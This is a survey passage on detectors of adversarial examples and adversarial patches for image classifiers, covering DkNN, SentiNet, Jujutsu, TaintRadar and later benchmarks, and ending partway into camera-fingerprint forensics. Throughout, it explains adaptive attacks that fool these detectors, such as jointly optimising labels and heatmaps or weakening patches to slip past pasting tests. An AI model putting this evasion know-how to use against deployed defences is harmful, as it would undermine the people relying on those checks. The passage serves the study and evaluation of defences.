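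The new attack lowered accuracy much more than Papernot and McDaniel's earlier attack. On MNIST with $k=75$, DkNN was 98.8% accurate on clean images. When each pixel could change by up to 0.2, accuracy fell to 88.9% under the earlier attack and 17.4% under the new one. At a limit of 0.3, the new attack reduced accuracy to zero. These limits are large, since 0.2 is 51 brightness levels out of 255, but the digits were usually still legible.

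In one example, a perturbed 6 still had mostly 6s as neighbours at the first layer, but nearly all 5s at the last. An examiner who saw only the last layer's neighbours would have found apparently strong support for the wrong label.

Sitawarin and Wagner found that rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 caught many of these images but reduced accuracy on clean digits from 98.8% to 91.2%. Of the adversarial images, 28% of those made with the 0.2 limit still passed, as did 43% of those made with the 0.3 limit.

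DkNN rejects some clean images because of how it defines credibility. A credibility below 0.1 means that fewer than a tenth of the calibration images had at least as much disagreement. If new clean images resemble the calibration images, up to about a tenth of them will fall below that cut-off. Raising the cut-off to catch more attacks would also reject more clean images.

The attack was also not designed to raise credibility. When Sitawarin and Wagner limited the $\ell_2$ norm instead of the largest change to a pixel, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the successful adversarial images had an average credibility of 0.38, compared with 0.66 for clean images. An attacker who added credibility to the objective could probably achieve higher values. Sitawarin and Wagner still considered credibility a more robust warning sign than the network's probabilities.

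### Repairs with adversarial training

Nearest neighbours are only as reliable as the features used to find them. In a second paper, *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019), the same researchers took features from a single layer of an adversarially trained network and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

On photographs, replacing the final layer with a neighbour vote helped only when the features were already fairly robust. For the adversarially trained network, the vote raised the average $\ell_2$ change needed to alter a label from 1.24 to 2.30, and clean accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 79.5%. An ordinary network was 93.0% accurate on clean images, but a change of 0.21 was enough to fool it, and the vote lowered this to 0.14.

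The gain from 1.24 to 2.30 may be partly due to the use of different attacks. Sitawarin and Wagner used the C&W attack on the networks without a vote and a version of their own attack on those with one, and they acknowledge that their attack probably doesn't find the smallest possible change. One of their digit models at first looked very robust because the attack followed misleading gradients. A much slower attack that used only the output labels then found far smaller changes, averaging about 2.0 over the first hundred test images.

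They also built a version with a guarantee, which gives an image the label of its nearest training image. The bound for nearest-prototype classifiers also applies here. To extend it from embeddings to pixels, they trained an encoder that never places the embeddings of two images further apart than the images themselves, so the stretch factor $L$ is 1. On MNIST, this classifier was 97.0% accurate. It guaranteed the label of 80% of test images against $\ell_2$ changes of up to 0.5, but only 36% against changes of up to 1.

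*Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors* (Wang, Chen and Hero, 2021) searches for neighbours among both clean training images and adversarial copies made with PGD, which keep their true labels. The method gives more weight to whichever group is closer. The table shows its results on CIFAR-10, in percent, with PGD changing each pixel by up to 8 out of 255.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD |
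|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.2 | 0.06 |
| DkNN on an ordinary network | 91.8 | 0.06 |
| Adversarially trained network | 85.6 | 31.6 |
| The same training, with neighbours among clean images | 79.9 | 46.7 |
| The same training, with neighbours among clean and perturbed images | 78.4 | 50.5 |

Most of the improvement came from adversarial training and from using neighbours at all. Adding perturbed images to the references contributed just under four percentage points. On MNIST, the full method was 68.3% accurate under PGD, and its clean accuracy was less than one percentage point below DkNN's.

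These figures probably overstate the protection, because PGD followed the gradient of the network's own loss even though the neighbour vote decided the label. Wang and colleagues didn't report results for an attack like the one that had broken DkNN two years earlier.

### Do the supporting images lie nearby?

DkNN examines the labels of an image's neighbours. *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) instead checks whether the neighbours are also the training images that most influenced the prediction. The two groups usually matched or lay close together for clean images, but tended to be far apart for adversarial ones.

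To find the supporting images, Cohen and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate what would happen if a training image $z$ had slightly more weight in training. The effect on the loss for a test image $z_{\text{test}}$ is

$$I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta)^{T}\,H_\theta^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

Each gradient gives the direction of change in the network's weights $\theta$ that increases the loss on that image fastest. The matrix $H_\theta$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss and accounts for how easily the weights move in each direction. A negative value means that giving $z$ more weight in training would lower the test loss, so $z$ supports the prediction.

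Suppose a network has two weights and $H_\theta$ is the identity matrix, which has no effect on the calculation. If the test image has the gradient (2, 1), a training image with the gradient (1, 0) has an influence of −2 and is helpful. One with the gradient (−1, 1) has an influence of −(−2 + 1) = 1 and is harmful.

The detector selects the $M$ most helpful and $M$ most harmful training images. It then measures each one's distance from the test image in the embedding space and its rank among the test image's neighbours. The three most helpful images might rank 2nd, 5th and 11th for a clean image but 900th, 2,400th and 6,000th for an adversarial one. A logistic regression, trained on clean and attacked images, uses these ranks and distances to classify the test image as clean or adversarial.

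Cohen and colleagues compared this detector with three others, including one they built from DkNN's scores. They used six attacks on three image datasets. The table gives the AUC in percent for three of the attacks. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Images | Detector | PGD | C&W | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN scores | 86.8 | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Influence and neighbours | 98.3 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
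| CIFAR-100 | DkNN scores | 73.8 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Influence and neighbours | 96.6 | 96.5 | 77.2 |

The detector's training data included examples of the attack it was tested on. Cohen and colleagues also trained it only on FGSM, using just the network's last embedding layer, and tested it on the other five attacks, including DeepFool, which repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest class boundary. Its AUC on those five ranged from 87.0% to 99.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 70.5% to 93.2% on CIFAR-100.

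The distances to the most helpful training images carried much of the information. For DeepFool on CIFAR-10, they alone gave an AUC of 99.79%, compared with 99.82% for all four sets of features. Finding those images still requires the influence calculation, which has to cover every training image for each new input. This was so slow that Cohen and colleagues used a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images when they processed the test set.

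Cohen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how the detector worked but not the parameters of its logistic regression. This attacker modified the C&W attack to keep the adversarial image close to the training images that were most helpful for the original image. On CIFAR-10, the detector's accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 90.8%, and they concluded that it was robust in a white-box setting.

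The test doesn't support such a broad conclusion. The images that helped the original prediction presumably belong mostly to the original class, so the added term pulls the input back towards the class it is supposed to leave. The detector, however, checks how close the input is to images that support the new, false label. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they should have targeted the adversarial image's own neighbours, but they considered this infeasible because the neighbour search has no derivative.

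Sitawarin and Wagner had avoided the same obstacle by choosing target-class images in advance. An attacker could likewise choose training images likely to support the false label and move the input towards them. The modified attack also lowered the DkNN-based detector's accuracy by only 2.5 points, another sign that the attack was weak.

### Comparing explanations with those of clean images

Explanations can also be compared. If an adversarial image gets its label for unusual reasons, its explanation should look different from those of clean images with that label. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) tested this with SHAP, dividing each class's score among the neurons in the second-to-last layer instead of among areas of the picture. With 64 neurons and ten classes, each CIFAR-10 image had a signature of 640 numbers.

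In one example, an attack made the classifier label a car "cat". The signatures of normal cars had five distinctive rows. The attacked car's signature kept two of them and gained part of the pattern typical of cats. A person could see this mixture in a plot of the signature, but the plot doesn't mark any region of the photograph.

Fidel and colleagues trained a second neural network to separate the signatures of clean inputs from those of attacked inputs. Its AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST. To simulate an unknown attack, they left out one attack at a time during training, and the AUC was nearly the same, at 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST. But they counted versions of one attack with different norms as separate attacks, so other versions of the omitted attack could remain in the training data.

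They left attacks on the detector to future work and said these would be difficult because the SHAP calculation isn't differentiable. The neighbour vote isn't differentiable either, but a smooth approximation was enough to attack it.

The detector in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (Ko and Lim, 2021) needs no adversarial images for training. It uses a heatmap of the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to each pixel. For each digit in MNIST, Ko and Lim trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on heatmaps from clean training images. An autoencoder is worse at reconstructing patterns unlike those it was trained on, so the detector reconstructs an image's heatmap with the predicted digit's autoencoder and flags the image if the error is above a threshold.

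With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the detector's average AUC was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for PGD. These attacks used the classifier's weights but weren't designed to account for the detector. Unlike DkNN, which retrieves the training examples nearest to an input, the autoencoder learns what normal heatmaps have in common. The detector can therefore show where the reconstruction failed, but not a clean image that the suspect one should have resembled.

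This approach suits digits because two 7s are drawn in much the same way and in the same place. Photographs of one class vary far more, so their normal explanations should vary more too. The results in *CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) are consistent with this. The method removes each filter in the last convolutional layer in turn and records how much the probability of the predicted class falls. If removing a filter lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.84, the filter's score is 0.06. If removing it raises the probability, the score is negative.

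CausAdv then compares the input image's list of scores with the lists for clean reference images. Each class has one reference, the image that the network classified with the highest probability. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, CausAdv flags an image if the predicted class isn't among the five whose reference lists correlate best with the image's list. On CIFAR-10, it flags an image if the correlation between its list and the reference list for the predicted class is below 0.5.

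On ImageNet, Debbi reports true positive rates of 66% to 100%, depending on the attack, but a false positive rate of 29.8%. On CIFAR-10, the true positive rates were 70% to 88% and the false positive rate was 10.1%. A single reference image evidently can't represent all the normal ways a network recognises an ImageNet class.

The true positive rates are also hard to interpret because they include images on which the attack failed. On CIFAR-10, one version of BIM produced its target label for only 6.1% of the images, yet CausAdv flagged 88.4% of all the images BIM had altered. Most of the flagged images therefore did not receive the target label. CausAdv may have detected the noise itself, which changed pixels by up to 24 out of 255.

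The 100% detection rate came from BIM on ImageNet, where every filter scored zero, probably because BIM had pushed the predicted probability so close to 1 that removing any one filter made no measurable difference. An attacker could try to avoid this by stopping the attack earlier. Debbi tested only standard attacks, none of which were designed to evade CausAdv.

CausAdv can also produce a heatmap showing where the filters that mattered most for the reference image are active in the suspect image. In Debbi's examples, the maps for clean images covered the object, while those for adversarial images were scattered or covered nothing relevant. Debbi offers the heatmaps as a visual aid and didn't measure how often people would judge images correctly with them.

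### "Attacks Meet Interpretability"

A face recognition network ought to rely on features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, a 2018 paper by Tao and colleagues, introduced a detector called AmI based on this expectation. AmI identifies the neurons associated with these features, strengthens them and weakens the others. If the altered network and the original recognise different people in a picture, AmI flags the picture as adversarial.

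Nicholas Carlini replied in 2019 that the C&W attack could evade AmI. Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, then re-examined both the method and the reply. They found that AmI's results depended heavily on a parameter, $\beta$, that the original paper didn't define. It appears in the rule for strengthening a neuron with value $v$:

$$v'=\epsilon v+\left(1-e^{-\frac{v-v_{\min}}{\beta\sigma}}\right)v$$

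where $\epsilon$ is 1.15 by default, $v_{\min}$ is the minimum value and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. If $v$ is two standard deviations above the minimum, the default $\beta$ of 60 multiplies it by 1.18, whereas a $\beta$ of 5 multiplies it by 1.48. A lower $\beta$ therefore changes the network more and makes it more likely that the two predictions will differ.

The 2018 paper reported detection rates of 85% to 98% on six attacks. With the default $\beta$, Ma and Ye measured 19% to 66%. They could reproduce the published rates only by choosing a different $\beta$, from 8 to 19, for nearly every attack. A defender wouldn't know which attack to expect, so they couldn't choose $\beta$ this way.

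The original test set contained only adversarial images, so it couldn't reveal false positives. Ma and Ye generated 6,705 images using Carlini's code, though most didn't fool the face recognition network in their tests. With $\beta$ set to 60, AmI missed three images that did fool the network, in line with Carlini's criticism. With $\beta$ set to 5, AmI flagged every image that fooled the network, but it also flagged 4,948 of the 5,385 (92%) that the network had recognised correctly, which is too many false alarms for the detector to be of much use.

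Ma and Ye also found that detection varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network. They based this on at most four images per case, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for the effect of $\beta$.

### Attacking the label and the heatmap together

All the detectors that compare explanations rely on the assumption that changing the label will also make the explanation look abnormal. An attacker can work against this assumption by optimising the label and the explanation together. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2020, describes such attacks on image classifiers. The resulting images get the wrong label but have heatmaps similar to those of clean images.

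The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\left(f(x+\delta),t\right)+\lambda\,\lVert h(x+\delta)-h^{*}\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ gives the image the attacker's chosen label $t$. The second is small when the image's heatmap $h$ is close to the heatmap $h^{*}$ that the attacker wants. The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the heatmap matters.

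Suppose one perturbation has a label loss of 0.1 and a heatmap difference of 0.8, and another has 0.3 and 0.1. An attacker who cares only about the label would choose the first. With $\lambda=1$, the totals are 0.9 and 0.4, so the second is better as long as a label loss of 0.3 is still low enough to change the label.

This attack requires the gradient of the heatmap. If the heatmap is itself a gradient, the attacker needs second derivatives. These are often not useful in a ReLU network because each ReLU is made of two straight lines. Replacing ReLU with a smooth curve during the attack can solve this problem, much as the sigmoid did for the neighbour vote.

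The best choice of $h^{*}$ depends on who or what will check the explanation. To reassure a person looking at a photograph of a dog, the attacker would keep the heatmap on the dog. Ko and Lim's detector compares the heatmap with those typical of the predicted class, so a perturbed 6 that the classifier labels "5" would need a heatmap typical of a 5. The attacker could also avoid choosing $h^{*}$ by adding the autoencoder's reconstruction error to the objective, which would lead the search towards any heatmap the detector accepts.

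## Pasting the suspect region onto clean images

An attacker can make a heatmap look normal, but has less control over how a region affects the classifier once it is pasted onto another image. *SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) applies this idea to detect adversarial patches. It uses a heatmap only to choose a suspect region, then pastes that region onto clean images. If the classifier gives most of them the suspect image's label, the region can override almost anything else in a picture, which ordinary objects seldom do.

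The test is meant for attacks that are localized (confined to a small area) and universal (effective on many different images), such as the toaster sticker and backdoor triggers.

### SentiNet step by step

SentiNet needs the classifier and a set of clean images, usually 100, but no examples of attacks. In the toaster sticker example, the classifier labels a photograph of a banana beside the sticker as "toaster".

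1. SentiNet divides the photograph into segments, classifies each one separately and keeps the two most confident labels other than "toaster". One of them will probably be "banana".
2. It computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for "toaster" and one for each of the other labels, and turns each into a mask by keeping everything above 15% of the maximum. It then subtracts the other masks from the "toaster" mask. This removes areas that also support "banana" and should leave the sticker. The original "toaster" mask remains a candidate too.
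3. It cuts out the masked region, pastes it onto the clean images and counts how many the classifier now labels "toaster".
4. It repeats the pasting with an inert pattern, such as random noise, in place of the region's contents, and records the classifier's average confidence.
5. It compares the count and the confidence with a boundary learned from clean images.

Step 4 is there because a large region can change labels just by covering the objects underneath. Noise of the same size and shape covers them equally well, so if the classifier stays confident despite the noise, the region's contents must have caused the changed labels.

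SentiNet learns the boundary by taking both measurements for regions from clean images and fitting a curve along the upper edge of the resulting points. It flags a new image if its point lies more than a set margin beyond the curve.

The following example uses invented counts and leaves out the margin. Its boundary is a straight line that falls from a confidence of 0.90 at a count of 0 to 0.30 at a count of 100.

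| Suspect region | Clean images that take its label | Average confidence with noise | Boundary at that count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster sticker | 92 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.35 | Flagged |
| Small dog's head | 6 of 100 | 0.83 | 0.86 | Accepted |
| Dog filling half the picture | 60 of 100 | 0.35 | 0.54 | Accepted |

Pasting the large dog onto clean images changes many labels, but pasting noise in its place also leaves the classifier unsure. Only the sticker changes many labels while noise in its place leaves the classifier confident.

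The pasting test also checks whether the heatmap marked the right area, which a prototype match does not. If Grad-CAM marks the wrong area, pasting that area will usually change few labels, and SentiNet will miss the attack instead of flagging a harmless object.

### Results on stickers and backdoors

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three networks. The detection rates count only images in which the attack had changed the label.

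| Attack | Detected (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a tampered face recognition network | 99.2 | 0.3 |
| Digital toaster patch | 98.5 | 4.8 |
| Two digital toaster patches | 99.2 | 4.8 |
| Printed toaster patch | 93.7 | 9.8 |
| Flower sticker for a tampered road-sign detector | 85.0 | 13.1 |

The digital test used 400 photographs, each with the patch at a random position and covering about a quarter of the picture. The patch fooled the classifier on 338 of them, and SentiNet caught 333. The printed test used video of a banana with and without the patch, which gave 541 attacked frames and 610 clean ones. All the frames show the same banana and at most one printed patch, so the test was much narrower than the number of frames suggests.

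In the road-sign test, the attacker had trained the network to classify a stop sign with a yellow flower on it as a warning sign. Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker result to that network's coarser heatmap, whose masks included parts of the sign unrelated to the flower.

### Why strength and concealment conflict

An attacker who knows about SentiNet could try to hide the patch from Grad-CAM. Chou and colleagues found that noise spread over a whole image could produce almost any heatmap, but noise confined to the patch could not move the heatmap elsewhere. They therefore optimised patches for two aims at once, getting the label "toaster" and making the heatmap as faint as possible. For each of a range of weightings between these aims, they made 40 patches and tested each on 100 images. They counted a patch as hidden if its overlap with the Grad-CAM region was below 0.5. As the label's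 weight rose, more patches fooled the classifier and fewer stayed hidden. At the best weighting, only about 10% of attempts did both.

The two aims conflict because Grad-CAM adds up the activations that raise a label's score. A patch that makes the classifier label any picture "toaster" must produce strong activations of this kind, which brighten the heatmap.

The pasting test creates a second conflict for the attacker. In the invented example, a region with a noise confidence of 0.85 stays below the boundary only if pasting it changes at most 8 of the 100 labels. An attacker could weaken the sticker until it passed, but it would then change the label of only about 8% of pictures.

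Hiding a patch from people also weakens it. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, a survey by Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), describes patches disguised as QR codes, which became less effective as the disguise improved. Another attack, LaVAN, used smaller patches than the toaster sticker with similar success, but they did not work reliably when rotated or moved.

A patch is much easier to hide from the heatmap when it has to work on only one image. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, optimised a separate patch for each of 50,000 photographs, covering about 8% of the picture in the top-left corner. Ordinary patches produced the attacker's chosen label almost every time, and 76.3% of the heatmap's brightness fell on the patch. When the attack also penalised brightness there, the patches still produced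 the chosen label 77.9% of the time, with only 6.8% of the brightness on the patch, less than the 8.2% that a uniform heatmap would have put there.

This result is far from the 10% that Chou and colleagues found, and Grad-CAM may help explain the difference. The network was a version of VGG19, where Grad-CAM's averaging over the grid can misestimate a channel's effect at a given location. A patch in the corner may therefore raise the score through channels with a low average weight. It may also brighten cells just outside its borders, which the brightness measure doesn't count.

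Subramanya and colleagues report that their method also works for universal patches, so the 10% figure may be partly due to how Chou and colleagues designed their attack. They did not test their patches on SentiNet, whose masks don't depend only on the heatmap for the attacker's label.

### Attacks outside SentiNet's reach

Chou and colleagues name three kinds of attack that could defeat the test. One is a large, partly transparent patch. Like the large dog, it covers so much of the clean images that noise in its place lowers the classifier's confidence. In their tests, patches larger than 0.35 relative to the image could pass the boundary and still fool the classifier 90% of the time.

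Another is a patch made for a single image, which may do nothing when pasted elsewhere. The third is an attack split into separate pieces, each of which may be too weak to change a label by itself. SentiNet did find both stickers in 97.4% of the images with two toaster stickers, but each of those stickers could fool the classifier alone.

The weakness against single-image patches is especially important for forensics. A sticker on a road sign has to work from many angles and in many scenes, but a forger usually edits one picture and can optimise the change for that picture alone, so the conflict that protects SentiNet largely disappears.

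An examiner also could not simply replace SentiNet's object classifier with a forgery detector. Pasting any region onto an authentic photograph creates a splice, so a good forgery detector should flag the result even if the region is authentic. The noise version would also be a splice, so comparing the two would reveal little.

### Jujutsu

*Jujutsu* (Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) changed both how the detector finds the suspect region and where it pastes that region. It computes gradients for many slightly noisy copies of the image and averages them into a heatmap. It then blurs the heatmap, so that a dense cluster of bright pixels stands out more than a single bright pixel. Finally, it draws a box around the brightest point, covering about 20% of the picture.

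Jujutsu pastes the box onto two clean images, over the area of each that matters least to the classifier, so that a harmless region is less likely to cover the main object. If the classifier gives both images the suspect image's label, Jujutsu flags the region.

Jujutsu then erases some or all of the suspect region and fills the gap with content from a generative network. If the repaired image keeps its original label, Jujutsu withdraws the warning, since removing a real adversarial patch should have changed the label. If the label changes, Jujutsu outputs the new one.

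On four datasets, with patches covering 5% to 7% of the image, the pasting test caught 95.9% of attacks on average and had a false alarm rate of 3.3%. Repairing the whole region lowered the false alarm rate to 0.7% with almost no loss of detection. Detection was much lower, at 69.1%, for the smallest patches on celebrity faces. These patches were also the least successful at fooling the classifier.

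Chen and colleagues also ran SentiNet on one of these datasets, ImageNet. It detected 73.0% of the attacks with a false alarm rate of 7.7%, compared with 96.9% and 1.7% for Jujutsu. They found that SentiNet's subtraction step sometimes removed the patch along with the areas shared by several heatmaps. Their patches were also much smaller than the ones SentiNet was originally tested on, which may explain part of the difference.

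For an adaptive attack, Chen and colleagues trained patches to produce a chosen label while keeping the heatmap faint over the patch. Average success fell from 99% against undefended classifiers to 4.9% against Jujutsu. This is consistent with the conflict that Chou and colleagues described, but computing the heatmap at every step was so slow that Chen and colleagues used 200 training images instead of 2,000 and averaged 5 noisy copies instead of 50. Even so, one patch took 18 days. A better-optimised attack might succeed more often.

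A simpler attack did better. Chen and colleagues trained patches to keep working after Jujutsu had erased half of the suspect region. These patches succeeded 48% of the time on average when Jujutsu erased only half of the region, and 22% when it erased all of it. On ImageNet, this training lowered the patch's basic success rate from 99% to 76.8%, and Jujutsu then failed to detect 23.5% of the attacked images.

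A weaker patch can thus be more dangerous than a strong one, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a patch fools the classifier on any given picture with probability $p$, independently of the others, and Jujutsu always finds it. The patch gets through if it works on the suspect image but fails on at least one of the two clean images, which has probability

$$p(1-p^2)=p-p^3$$

For $p=0.99$ this is 2%, and for $p=0.77$ it is 31%. The maximum is 38%, at $p\approx0.58$. Real pictures aren't independent in this way, and the repair step may still remove the patch. But a deliberately weakened patch can evade a test on two clean images much more easily than SentiNet's test on 100.

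Jujutsu also shares SentiNet's difficulty with patches that work on only one image. The attack in *IAP* (2025) chooses a patch's position and pixels to make it hard for people to see. Its patches were computed against the undefended classifier, and they got past Jujutsu and five other defences with high success rates. An older attack, Google Patch, had success rates from 0% to 46.8% against the same six defences.

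### Critical-region analysis

*Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents TaintRadar, a detector that doesn't require the patch to work on other images. It removes a region from the suspect image and measures how far the predicted label falls in the classifier's ranking. It uses clean images only to set its thresholds, so it has no reference example to show beside the suspect region.

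Removing a large region would also lower the ranking of a normal object, so TaintRadar tries to keep the region small in clean images. It first covers the area that most supports the prediction and notes the $K$ labels whose scores rise most. These are the labels that the covered area had been suppressing. For each such label $l$, it computes a Grad-CAM map with the sign reversed, which marks the places that lower the label's score, and turns it into a mask $M_l$. It then keeps only the area common to all the masks:

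$$M=\bigcap_{l=1}^{K}M_l$$

An adversarial patch has to suppress many labels from one small area, so the masks overlap there. In a normal image, different parts of an object suppress different labels, so the masks have little overlap.

TaintRadar fills the common area with a neutral pattern and classifies the image again. On ImageNet, it used $K=9$ and flagged an image if its label dropped more than two places. For instance, it would flag an image whose "toaster" label fell from 1st to 40th but accept one whose "dog" label fell to 2nd.

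Li and colleagues compared TaintRadar with their own reproduction of SentiNet, using patches they had optimised on different numbers of images. The table shows the percentage of successful attacks that each detector caught with a patch of size 0.4 in the bottom-right corner.

| Images used to make the patch | SentiNet | TaintRadar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.3 | 91.5 |
| 4 | 97.5 | 97.2 |
| 16 | 99.8 | 97.3 |

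SentiNet did at least as well when the patch generalised to other pictures, but worse when it came from a single image. The paper's SentiNet detection rates for randomly placed patches are nearly all identical to the second decimal in two different experiments, so at least one set is probably wrong.

The gap between the detectors was wider for adversarial glasses, which make a face recognition network mistake one particular person for another. SentiNet flagged 0.7% of the successful attacks and TaintRadar flagged 73.4%, with false alarm rates of 2% and 5.5%, respectively. SentiNet missed nearly all of the attacks because pasting the glasses onto other people's faces had almost no effect on the labels the network gave them.

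An attacker can make TaintRadar less effective by choosing a false label that the classifier already ranks highly, so that the label's rank won't fall far when the patch is removed. This lowered detection to 68.4% for patches made for images of one class. Detection remained at 91.8% for universal patches, probably because no single false label ranks highly in every kind of picture.

Li and colleagues also attacked the whole procedure at once. To get a useful gradient, they replaced the hard-edged masks with sigmoids that became steeper during the attack. The attack succeeded on 25% of 200 images while changing 7% of each picture. They were aiming for the label "toaster" but never got it, even with TaintRadar switched off. A much stronger attack is probably possible, so 25% is better read as a minimum.

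### Later tests of patch defences

Two broader studies from 2025 tested closely related defences against several patches at once and against attackers who knew the defence. Neither study included SentiNet, Jujutsu or TaintRadar.

*SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) compares its detector with four others, including Themis, Jedi and NAPGuard. Themis covers each suspicious area in turn and raises an alarm if covering one changes the classifier's output. Jedi covers areas whose pixel values are unusually varied. NAPGuard is a network trained to recognise patches.

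Unlike all of these methods, SpaNN takes a map of activity from the classifier's first layer, applies 20 thresholds from 0 to 95% of the maximum, and groups the cells above each threshold into clusters. A small network then detects attacks from how the number and shape of the clusters change across thresholds. Because SpaNN uses many thresholds, an attacker can't evade it just by keeping a patch's activity below one of them.

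The table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet for attacks that changed the label. Half of the images were clean, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Patches per image | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
| 2 | 96.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
| 4 | 97.3 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 |

Themis was the best detector when an image had one patch but was only slightly better than guessing when it had four. It assumes that an image contains at most one patch, and if it covers only one of several, the others can preserve the false label. Any detector that removes one region and checks whether the label changes could fail in this way. SpaNN avoids the problem because it doesn't use the label, but it can't show that the area it found caused the error.

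Byrd Victorica and colleagues then trained patches both to hide people from an object detector and to evade SpaNN. As the attack put more weight on evasion, the patches' success at hiding people fell faster than SpaNN's detection rate. The same patches also lowered the detection rates of Jedi and Themis, which the attack had not targeted, well below the rates their original papers reported for adaptive attacks.

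Part of that drop may be misleading, because some of the patches that Jedi and Themis missed were probably harmless. Both methods raise an alarm only if covering an area changes the output, so they can't detect a patch that has stopped working.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 11 defences on 94,000 images with 94 kinds of patch. Most of their tests used patches that hide people from a detector. They scored the defences by the detector's average precision, which is 100% if it finds every person without mistakes. Without a defence, the average score was 30.7%. The best defences, NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard, raised it to about 76%, while Jedi raised it to 58.9%.

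These scores are for attacks that ignored the defence. Zheng and colleagues then designed adaptive attacks, with the following results.

| Defence | How it finds a patch | Under adaptive attack | Their explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAD | Looks for areas unlike their surroundings and outlines them with a large segmentation model | Largely held | The model is too complex to give useful gradients |
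| DIFFender | Uses a diffusion model to find unusual areas | Held better than NutNet, another generative defence | The diffusion model's randomness disrupts the attack |
| Jedi | Looks for highly varied pixel values | Held fairly well | A less varied patch is also less effective |
| Zmask | Looks for unusually strong activations | Held fairly well | Weaker activations make the patch less effective |
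| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes between pixels | Fell | A smooth patch can still work |
| SAC | Uses a network trained to outline patches | Fell | Its gradients are easy to obtain |

The explanations for PAD and DIFFender give less reason for confidence than those for Jedi and Zmask. Gradients that are hard to compute may only delay an attacker, as with the nearest-neighbour detectors that researchers broke once they found a smooth approximation. Jedi and Zmask detect properties that the patch needs to work, so even an attacker with perfect gradients has to weaken the patch to evade them. However, the performance they maintained was lower to begin with, and *IAP* also lists Jedi among the defences it got past.

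NAPGuard's masks matched the patches most accurately, but NutNet stopped more attacks. In tests with printed patches, PAD often misidentified people as patches and removed them, so the object detector still missed them. PAD also took about 30 seconds per image.

Certified defences avoid the problem of adaptive attacks by proving that no patch within stated limits can succeed. In one test with a single patch, the certified defence ObjectSeeker reached an average precision of 69.2%, compared with 87.4% for NutNet. ObjectSeeker's guarantee depends on assumptions about the size and number of patches, and the computation required rises steeply with the number of patches.

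Patches that imitate natural images, such as pictures of dogs, were the hardest to find. NAPGuard's mask had an overlap of 77.2% with patches from T-SEA, an ordinary attack, but only 10.6% with patches from GNAP, which makes natural-looking ones. But the GNAP patches also did much less harm. Without a defence, average precision was 73.5% under GNAP and 36.6% under T-SEA.

Zheng and colleagues found that natural-looking patches were hard to detect mainly because they differed from the patches in the defences' training data. After retraining on the new collection, SAC raised average precision under AdvCloak, an attack left out of the training data, from 4.2% to 71.3%. They didn't report whether retraining also helped against adaptive attacks.

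An attack can use an adversarial texture instead of a patch. The texture can cover a whole garment, which leaves no small region to cut out and paste elsewhere. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that, as far as its authors know, researchers had evaluated earlier defences against physical attacks only on patches.

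## Comparing a region with the rest of the image or with authentic photographs

To look for forgery, an examiner can use the rest of the suspect picture as a reference instead of SentiNet's pasting test, which doesn't apply to this task. All the pixels of an untouched photograph have passed through the same camera and software, so the traces of that processing should be consistent across the picture.

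Capturing and processing an image leaves traces at several stages. In most cameras, each sensor pixel records only one colour, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels by a fixed rule. JPEG compression then divides the image into 8×8-pixel blocks and leaves a faint grid. Later resizing or recompression adds traces across the whole image. A pasted object carries traces from its own camera and editing history. If the forger places it at random, its old JPEG grid has only a 1 in 64 chance of lining up with the new one.

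This comparison can work without examples of forgeries, but it needs an untouched area large enough to show what is normal. A fully generated picture may have no inconsistent regions to detect. In a copy-move forgery, the copied region comes from the same camera as the rest of the image, so only traces that depend on position, such as the JPEG grid, can reveal the copy.

### Camera sensor fingerprints

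Small manufacturing differences make some pixels on a sensor slightly more sensitive to light than others. This pattern differs even between two cameras of the same model, so it can serve as a fingerprint. Jan Lukáš, Jessica Fridrich and Miroslav Goljan developed this way of identifying cameras in the mid-2000s.

To estimate the fingerprint, the examiner collects photographs $I_1, I_2, \dots$ known to come from the camera. A denoising filter $F$ removes the noise from each one, and subtracting the result from the photograph leaves the residual $W_i = I_i - F(I_i)$. The fingerprint at each pixel is then

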